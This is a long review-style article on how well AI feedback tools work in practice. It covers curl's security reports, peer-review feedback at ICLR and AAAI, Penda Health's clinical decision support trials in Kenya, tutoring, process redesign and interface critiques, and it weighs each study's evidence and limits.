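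The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They used the time to rest, review pending changes and improve the documentation, and no emergency arose. Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports stayed fairly infrequent in early August, but the pause did not solve the problem for long.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious flaws stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg accepts that the change does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. The maintainers considered dismissing LOW vulnerabilities, but the CVE system allows appeals, and another organisation could then issue a CVE number.

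Changes written with AI have also become more common, and some contributors seem not to understand what they submit. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). curl still runs AI review bots on pull requests and finds them useful alongside human reviewers. Eleven of the bugs from OSS Scanner's November batch were still unfixed on November 18, and Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

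### Other code and other projects

Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, and this affects both of OSS Scanner's rates. After years of audits and automated tests, few vulnerabilities remain, and most are minor. Stenberg expects AI tools to find a very large number of flaws in a project that has never used them. The share of findings that are vulnerabilities might well be higher there, but the share that are real problems could be lower if the project is poorly documented, because it would be harder for a tool to distinguish faults from intended behaviour.

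The curl record cannot be used to calculate a tool's recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain. It also includes only the reports that people or companies chose to send. A researcher may have discarded 50 false alarms before submitting one good report, and the maintainers would not know. Anthropic does not appear to say which model OSS Scanner uses, so its results are hard to attribute to a particular model.

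When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, said that they too were getting more and better reports. He called the poll unscientific, and people struggling with reports had more reason to answer. Fort quotes a reply to Stenberg's August comparison from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, saying that he was seeing the same for Linux.

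Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, and 127 security flaws fixed in Chrome, up from 30. These counts support the claim that projects are finding many more real flaws. They exclude reports that turned out to be ordinary bugs or false alarms, so they cannot confirm that other projects would see rates like curl's 11% and 91%.

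## Field trials with reviewers, clinicians and tutors

The records of review comments and security reports show what people did with AI advice, but not what they would have done without it. Someone who revises a text after reading a model's comment might have revised it anyway, and a team that adopts a review tool may differ from one that does not. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the advice at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally skilled, motivated and busy, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the advice.

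Some people revise their work without any AI comments, so a tool's log, which covers only those who received comments, can greatly overstate the tool's effect. In a trial at a scientific conference, 26.6% of peer reviewers who received AI comments revised their reviews, but so did 9.4% of those who received none.

Researchers who run a randomized trial still have to choose what to measure. They may count how many people changed their work, ask experts whether the work improved, or follow up with the patients and students the work was for.

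### AI comments on peer reviews

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, about four researchers review each submitted paper. Authors often complain that the reviews are vague, for example when a reviewer calls a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that comments on the reviews. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks, but it did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

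The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback this way and kept the other 22,364 as a control group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it along with the paper and drafted comments. Further calls to the same model merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or petty comments and put the rest into a standard format.

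Four automated checks then tested whether the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review, and followed the format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of these checks tested whether the feedback was true. The main protections against false comments were the earlier filtering step and a rule that the system could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper word for word. As a result, it rarely pointed out misunderstandings, and most of its comments were requests for reviewers to be more specific.

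Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system had no suggestions for another 2,692, and its feedback for 829 failed the checks. These last two groups make up 15.7% of the selected reviews. The paper gives 7.9% because it counts them as a share of all reviews, including the control group.

This affects the main comparison, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the system skipped as good enough, while the control group still includes such reviews. But even if nobody revised a skipped review, reviewers would still have revised 22.4% of all selected reviews, 13 points more than in the control group, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions.

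Reviewers followed an estimated 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 17.5%, which is close to the adoption rate for AI agents' code suggestions on GitHub. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the suggestions and judged whether reviewers had followed them.

To find out whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the new version in 89% of cases. However, the sample included only reviews whose authors had followed more than 60% of the feedback. The 89% therefore applies only to these reviewers, a minority of those who received feedback. The comparison also had no control group, and reviewers who revise without feedback probably improve their reviews too.

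A more specific review comment can still be wrong. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is clearer, but it requires more work, whereas the paper had already answered the original one. Nobody checked whether reviews in the feedback group contained fewer false claims about the papers than those in the control group. Added detail could even make a mistaken criticism more persuasive.

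The later effects were small. Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but both groups may have written more because they had more to read. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

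Reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had received it. They rated its relevance 4.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Their ratings of its usefulness (4.2) and constructiveness (3.9) were not clearly different from neutral. Some said the suggestions were redundant or dealt only with wording. People who had engaged with the tool were probably more likely to respond to the survey, since 57% of respondents said they had revised a review, more than twice the rate in the trial.

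### AI reviews at AAAI-26

A year later, every paper that entered full review for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received one complete review written by GPT-5 and clearly labelled as AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

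The model examined each paper in five stages.

1. Story: whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the contribution make sense.
2. Presentation: whether the paper is clear and well organised.
3. Evaluations: whether the experiments support the claims. Here the model could run code.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold. Here too it could run code.
5. Significance: how the paper relates to earlier published work, which the model could look up on the web.

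It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or the name of an author, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The AI reviews gave no score and no recommendation to accept or reject the paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase.

Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated their agreement with statements about that review from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the eight differences for which Biswas and colleagues give numbers.

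| Criterion | Better reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
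| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

This pattern suggests that the AI reviewer makes more good comments and more bad ones. In written remarks, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. They also complained of nitpicking and excessive length. The researchers checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found no invented references. The only mistake was a real paper listed under the wrong conference.

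Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no control group and the survey cannot show whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions. Everyone also knew which review came from a model, so the ratings were not blind. Only the human reviewers could recommend rejection, which may have led authors to rate their reviews lower. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. The AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members, so the overall figures depend partly on the mix of respondents.

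Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. Almost half agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and almost half agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

### Errors inserted into published papers

To measure recall, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors, one at a time, into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full workflow with a single prompt asking for a review. A model judge decided whether each review identified the inserted error. Two people also judged whether a peer reviewer should report each error in a sample of 35.

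| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full workflow | Sampled errors that both people considered valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full workflow found more errors of every type. Its recall was lowest for presentation and significance errors, but some of those it missed may not have been worth finding, because the two people accepted fewer than half of the sampled errors of these types. Combining the stages also lost some findings. The significance stage alone found 53% of significance errors, but the final review included only 45%.

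The test does not count false alarms, so a review gets credit for naming the inserted error no matter how many of its other objections are mistaken. Survey respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones. The 64% is therefore evidence that a careful author would learn something from such a review, but it does not measure how much time the author would spend on mistaken objections.

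### Errors in experts' own solutions

Models have also helped find mistakes that nobody planted. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, with answers worked out by the experts who supplied them. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex with web access, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

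The corrections were a by-product of Astra solving the problems, as it had not been asked to review anyone's work. The researchers had a reason to recheck a solution only if it disagreed with a model's answer, and would not have noticed a mistake that Astra shared. Astra also raised false alarms. Without web access, it wrongly declared two of the problems impossible to solve.

An answer key is not necessarily wrong when a model disagrees with it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) notes that the model may be wrong, or the grader may have failed to recognise a correct answer written in another form. For weaker models, the key is usually right. During work on *Physics* (2025), a collection of university problems, researchers looked for answers that two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, both gave but that contradicted the key. They worked out the answers to 122 such problems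 independently and confirmed errors in only six of the keys.

The difference comes from how often the models are wrong. As an invented example, suppose that two answer keys in 100 are faulty, and that a model solves both of those problems correctly. If it gets 40 of the other 98 problems wrong, it disagrees with the key 42 times, and only about 5% of these disagreements reveal a faulty key. If it gets just two of the others wrong, it disagrees four times, and half of these disagreements do. An objection that was hardly worth checking from an older model may therefore deserve an expert's attention now.

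In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. The model found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and had not seen reported before.

When a physics problem has a single answer, an expert can settle a dispute over it by repeating the calculation. A model's objection that a paper lacks novelty or importance is harder to settle. In their written remarks, respondents to the AAAI survey mentioned the models' weakness in judging novelty and importance most often.

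### A second opinion during clinic visits

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, and often work without a doctor to consult.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and comments on the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, and the clinician may open or ignore it. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription. The clinician always makes the final decision. The tool used GPT-4o, chosen partly for its speed.

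*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. Assigning clinicians rather than patients makes sense because clinicians who learn from the tool would also apply what they learned to patients they see without it. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without it, and almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool or that the study was about a tool.

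Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The error rates follow from these:

error rate without the tool = 1 / (visits per avoided error × relative reduction).

For treatment, this gives 1 / (13.9 × 0.127), or about 57%.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
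| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the difference for tests was only narrowly so. The reductions are worthwhile, but about half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error by the physicians' standard.

The physician raters saw only the records, not the patients, so some of the improvement may be in note-taking rather than care. By the end of the study, a typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history-taking fell the most, and clinicians can correct many of those by writing down answers they already have. But the raters also found fewer wrong medications and fewer incorrect main diagnoses, which better notes alone are less likely to explain.

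The physicians often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with two OpenAI models, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest this is possibly because the clinicians had written their notes with another model checking them. Advice from a model may improve a similar model's ratings of the work more than it improves people's ratings.

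The benefit also depended on how Penda's managers introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The table covers only the period after these changes, so it shows the combined effect of the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that only installs the software may not get the same benefit.

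Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda called them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors work there. Random assignment and blind ratings limit how much the company's involvement could have influenced the results, but it had an obvious interest in showing that its model improves medical care.

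### A later trial with patients' recovery as the main test

A second trial began in Penda's clinics on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of them work for Penda and none for OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

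Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. In Zimmerman, 1,088 patients had a clinician with the tool and 401 had one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients recover, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

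Experts again preferred the work done with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham, whose experts delivered the trial, leads with this result in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but the researchers had chosen recovery as the main outcome.

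Better decisions might not lead to a visible difference in recovery, partly because most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. If treatment errors cause half of all failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.87%, a difference of about one patient in 770. Detecting so small a change reliably would take roughly 180,000 patients in each group. The assumption that errors cause half of failures is a guess, but the researchers' own calculations also suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events.

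Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These figures are good for a fairly old model and resemble a precision rate, though they cover only the most serious warnings. Yet clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it justified in just 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the first study, nobody offered them incentives to use the tool.

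Some clinicians in the control group may have used the tool before the trial or learned its advice from colleagues, which would make the groups more alike. Penda already had regular audits and good records, so clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the first study had largely disappeared.

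An average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses can hide a few cases where the advice mattered a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. The case shows that the tool can help an individual child, but only a much larger trial could show how often this happens and whether bad advice in other cases offsets the benefit.

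### Tutors and different kinds of success

An older trial in education shows the clearest benefit for the people being served. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that gives online maths tutors suggestions for what to say next, modelled on how experienced teachers respond to mistakes. The trial included about 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. Students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was nine points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

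The tool mostly advised tutors before they replied, so the trial is weaker evidence about critiques of finished work. Its outcome, whether students mastered a topic, was also much easier to influence than recovery from an illness. Many students fail to master a topic in a given lesson, and what the tutor says directly affects whether they succeed. In the Kenyan trial, only about 2% of treatments failed, and much of that may have been outside the clinician's control. The two results therefore do not show that the advice to tutors was better than the advice to clinicians. Students who master a topic by the end of a lesson may also have forgotten it months later.

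The ICLR trial measured something further from the final purpose of peer review, which is to improve papers and help good ones get published. Longer, more specific reviews may or may not do that. The trial gives conferences good evidence for using such a tool to make reviews clearer, but not to make decisions more accurate. Similarly, a clinic could reasonably adopt AI Consult to improve its records and treatment plans, but could not yet promise patients a faster recovery.

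The effect of the advice probably also depends on who receives it. The students of weaker tutors gained most, and in the survey of ICLR reviewers, the more experienced ones were less likely to revise. They may have had less to improve, or been more confident in rejecting correct advice. Clinicians in Kenya often did not follow sound warnings, without good reason, so a low acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of expertise.

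## Studies of models that watch how people work

Most of the tools in the field trials commented on something a person had written, such as a peer review or a patient's record. A model can also look at how someone works, using a screen recording or a log of the steps in a process, or try out a website as a visitor would. It might suggest a formula to replace a series of manual edits, or an error message where a form silently rejects an entry.

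Advice about how someone works is harder to score than a bug report. There are several acceptable ways to clean up a spreadsheet column, and the best one depends on the person's aims. A method that saves two minutes per use but takes ten minutes to learn saves time overall only from the sixth use. Someone who has to justify every edit to an auditor may prefer a slower method.

Few studies have measured whether people worked faster or made fewer errors after following a model's advice. Most studies had people rate the advice, and others tested the suggested changes in a simulation or on test websites.

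### Recorded office tasks

Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024), in *WONDERBREAD*, published an early large test. Thirteen people recorded 2,928 demonstrations of 598 tasks, such as cancelling an order, on copies of four kinds of website. The average task took about eight steps and 37 seconds, and about five people demonstrated each one. Every demonstration includes a video, a log of clicks and keystrokes, and a written guide to the steps. GPT-4 had the best result on each of these tasks:

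| Task | Measure | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a guide to the recorded steps | F1 against a person's guide | 0.82 |
| Tell whether the person completed the task | F1 | 0.90 |
| Tell whether the person followed a guide exactly | F1 | 0.27 |
| Rank several people's guides to the same task | Correlation with a person's ranking | 0.06 |
| Improve a poor guide | Score from 1 to 5 | 3.43 → 4.82 |

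GPT-4 could usually tell whether someone had reached the goal, but not whether they had followed the prescribed steps. Its score for writing guides partly reflects guesswork, since it reached 0.49 when given only a short description of the task's goal, without the recording.

Ranking comes closest to giving advice, because a model has to recognise a better method before it can recommend one. GPT-4's rankings were almost unrelated to people's, perhaps partly because people disagree about which method is best. Its high score for improvement is less relevant than it looks, because the task was to make the guide match the recording more closely, so an accurate guide to a slow method could get full marks.

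GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models seem better at reading individual steps. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 25 recordings of people doing 14 short tasks in Excel. GPT-4.1 identified the actions with an average F1 of 90.5%, but it missed bolding in 58.3% of the sessions where someone used it, and font colour changes in 35.7%. The system looked at only one frame every five seconds, so it could miss brief actions. The test did not include judging which of two methods was better, so it does not show whether newer models still share GPT-4's weakness at ranking.

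### Redesigning a process from its log

Many organisations keep an event log, which records each step in every case they handle, when it happened and who did it. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) used such logs and GPT-5.5 to propose better processes.

1. Fixed rules search the log for places where one of seven standard changes might help, such as dropping a step that most cases skip, or handling cases one at a time instead of in batches.
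2. GPT-5.5 accepts or rejects each proposal, considering the figures, the meaning of the step and any outside rules that might apply.
3. GPT-5.5 resolves conflicts between the accepted proposals and puts them in order.
4. A program applies the remaining changes to a model of the process.

Rules propose the changes, and GPT-5.5 judges them. The researchers tested its judgement on 17 invented processes for which they knew the right changes. The rules made 34 proposals, of which 12 were right. GPT-5.5 kept all 12 and rejected ten of the 22 wrong ones, so half of the changes it accepted were wrong. Six of the processes needed no change, but five wrong changes to them remained in the final plan. The software speed benchmarks had no cases where the right answer was to change nothing.

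The steps in the invented processes had single letters as names, so GPT-5.5 could not tell from a name what a step was for. It may do better on real processes, but real logs have no answer key to check its answers against.

Sai and colleagues then redesigned two real processes and simulated each one 20 times before and after the changes. In the first, from 2012, the average time per case fell by 8.7%, from 5.5 to 5.0 hours. In the second, from 2017, it fell by 61.5%, from 24.0 to 9.2 hours.

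Most of the larger reduction came from no longer handling two steps in batches, and it depends heavily on an assumption about how long cases wait for a batch. The simulation built from the log did not include this waiting time, so the researchers added a wait to the original version, equal to the average time between batches, which the redesign then removed. If batches run at regular intervals and cases arrive steadily, the average wait is only half the interval, so the added waits may be too long.

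The simulation also did not measure quality. One change to the 2012 process removed the step where staff called customers back about offers. If those calls persuade some customers to accept, the organisation could lose business even as its simulated times improve. The researchers did not deploy either redesign or compare it with an expert's, and they recommend expert review before anyone uses the proposals. Their results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 can filter out some bad ideas, but weak evidence that a real organisation would save 61.5% of its time.

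### Critiques of user interfaces

Even experts miss many faults in an interface. In a heuristic evaluation, an expert checks a design against general principles, such as keeping users informed and letting them undo mistakes. An early study of the method, cited in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), found that one evaluator noticed 20–50% of the problems and five together noticed 55–90%.

Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, compared GPT-4o with three experts who had found 66 problems on a public website about mining. Given 20 screenshots of the site, GPT-4o found 14 of those problems (21.2%) and 27 that the experts had not listed. The researchers judged 24.3% of the problems it reported to be false alarms, including some that nobody could detect from a still image.

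If the 27 additions are real problems, the combined list has 93, of which GPT-4o found about 44% and the experts 71%. The 21.2% figure is therefore low partly because the experts' list was incomplete, as in the code review benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on visual design than on problems of control and efficiency, which might be expected because it could not click anything.

Recordings let a model see what happens after a click. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of 12 tasks in two web applications to Gemini 2.0 Flash. They showed 95 people with a background in software engineering the three problems the model had ranked most severe for one task. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the plausibility of the problems 4.04 on average and that of the proposed fixes 4.10. In a third of cases,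 they said they would not have noticed the problem themselves.

These ratings cover only the top three suggestions for each task, and nobody tried the fixes. A plausible suggestion can also lack evidence. One participant objected to a claim that a login page did not handle wrong codes, because the person in the recording had entered the right code. *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise asked reviewers whether the problems the model reported and the fixes it suggested were plausible.

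In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out the models' advice. Eight models each explored 41 small test websites, clicking controls and entering text, and wrote a report on each site. Claude Code then used the report to edit the site. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the sites from 1 to 5 on qualities such as navigation, feedback and recovery from errors. The average score was 3.27 before the edits. Edits based on GPT-5.4's reports raised it most, by 0.22, which is about an eighth of the distance to a perfect score. Edits based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports raised it least, by 0.14.

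Six people with experience in design or front-end programming also rated the edited sites without knowing which model had written the report. They too put GPT-5.4 first, and their ratings imply a larger gain, 0.35. But they put Kimi K2.5 sixth instead of second. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which could be due to chance with only eight models.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the critiques. The published gains are measured against the original sites, and Claude Code might have improved those sites without any critique. The comparison between models avoids this problem because the same agent made all the edits, but the largest difference between models is only 0.08 points. The study also did not measure whether ordinary visitors completed their tasks faster.

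Human designers still outperform models in some tests. In *PerceptUI* (2026), their critiques of phone screens scored higher than those of every language model tested. *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models agree moderately well with professional designers about how good an interface looks, but do not consistently turn that judgement into corrections.

### Assistants that volunteer advice

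People who ask for a review choose when to get it. An assistant that gives unrequested advice may interrupt them, so even correct advice can hinder them more than it helps.

Two studies of programming assistants counted how people responded when the assistant intervened. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 212 of 398 interventions (53.3%), for example by adapting the suggested code or replying. Another 48 (12.1%) disrupted their work, and they ignored or did not notice the other 138. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 interventions, developers' responses depended on the timing. They engaged with 52% of the interventions that came when they saved a finished set of changes. When an intervention followed their rejection of an AI edit, they engaged with it 31% of the time and dismissed it 62% of the time.

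In the first of these studies, there was one disruption for every 4.4 interventions that programmers engaged with. If we assume that a disruption wastes ten minutes, each of those interventions has to save at least 2.3 minutes on average, after subtracting the time spent reading it, to make up for the disruptions. As with adopted review comments, engagement does not show that the advice helped. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on such glasses, similarly warns designers of assistants that accepting a suggestion does not show that it helped.

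An assistant can also learn when a particular person wants help. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, which watches a user's screen and adjusts its behaviour after the user accepts or dismisses its suggestions. Ten people used it for a week in their everyday work. A thumbs-up counted as a correct intervention, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request for help as a missed opportunity. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten received no helpful suggestion.

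An F1 of 0.515 could mean that users never had to ask for help but about 35% of Coco's suggestions were helpful, or that every suggestion was helpful but Coco offered help on about 35% of the occasions when users wanted it. The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that did not learn, so some of the improvement may have come from users getting used to the assistant.

In a separate test with simulated users, the model behind Coco recognised 17% of the occasions for help before it adapted and 49% afterwards. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.7% to 24.9%, which is more than the slight increase Shao and colleagues describe. A user who dislikes interruptions might therefore prefer the model without adaptation.

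Saving suggestions until the end of a task avoids most of the interruption. Yan and colleagues did this with InvisibleMentor, which uses GPT-4.1 to look for inefficient steps in Excel recordings. Twenty people who used spreadsheets regularly completed a data task, then reviewed three suggestions from InvisibleMentor and three from Excel Copilot, Microsoft's built-in assistant. They rated InvisibleMentor's suggestions as clearer, more relevant and more useful, and most preferred it overall. A few would have liked advice during the task.

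InvisibleMentor had a recording of the person's work, while Copilot users had to describe their steps in writing. Using a recording helps people who struggle to explain what they are doing, but because the two systems received different information, the comparison does not show that InvisibleMentor would give better advice from the same information. Participants who chose to try suggestions on their spreadsheets rated them as more relevant, perhaps because they tried the ones that already looked promising. The study did not measure whether anyone did a later task faster or with fewer mistakes.

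### Constraints that a recording does not show

Advice that is sensible in general can be wrong for a particular case because the recording doesn't show the reason for a step. The rules in Sai and colleagues' paper would propose removing a step that 99.8% of cases skip and that takes 0.20 hours of work after a wait of 18.4 hours, 92 times as long.

Suppose that the step is a second approval at a bank that handles 10,000 loan applications. Only 20 of them go through it, and each takes 18.6 hours longer as a result. Removing the step would shorten the average case by

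20 × 18.6 hours / 10,000 = 0.037 hours, or about two minutes.

A slow step that almost nobody uses is usually a good candidate for removal, but not if the law requires it. Suppose the law requires a second approval for loans to the bank's own employees, and the 20 applicants all work there. The log contains the step's name and times, but not the law. If the bank follows the advice to remove the step, it will make unlawful loans, while a simulation that measures only time will record an improvement.

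Someone who knows the rule could still use the log to make a better suggestion. The wait accounts for 99% of the delay, so the bank could keep the approval and notify the second officer as soon as an employee applies. That would save nearly as much time as removing the step.

GPT-5.5 might avoid the mistake if the step had an informative name, such as "second approval, staff loan" rather than "review 2". Its instructions include a reminder that the log leaves out compliance rules, and it has to decide whether a step is redundant, an occasional quality check or mandatory. When the system has doubts about outside rules, it usually lowers its confidence and flags the proposal for a person to check, and it rarely rejects the proposal.

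Missing data can cause the same kind of error on a smaller scale. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user repeatedly used Find and Replace to standardise a column of genders. InvisibleMentor suggested this formula instead:

```
=IF(ISNUMBER(SEARCH("w",LOWER(A2))), "Woman", A2)
```

The formula writes "Woman" wherever the original entry contains the letter w. This is faster, and it works if only the entries for women contain that letter. But if a row that never appeared on the screen says "Unknown", the formula will change that to "Woman" too, without an error message.
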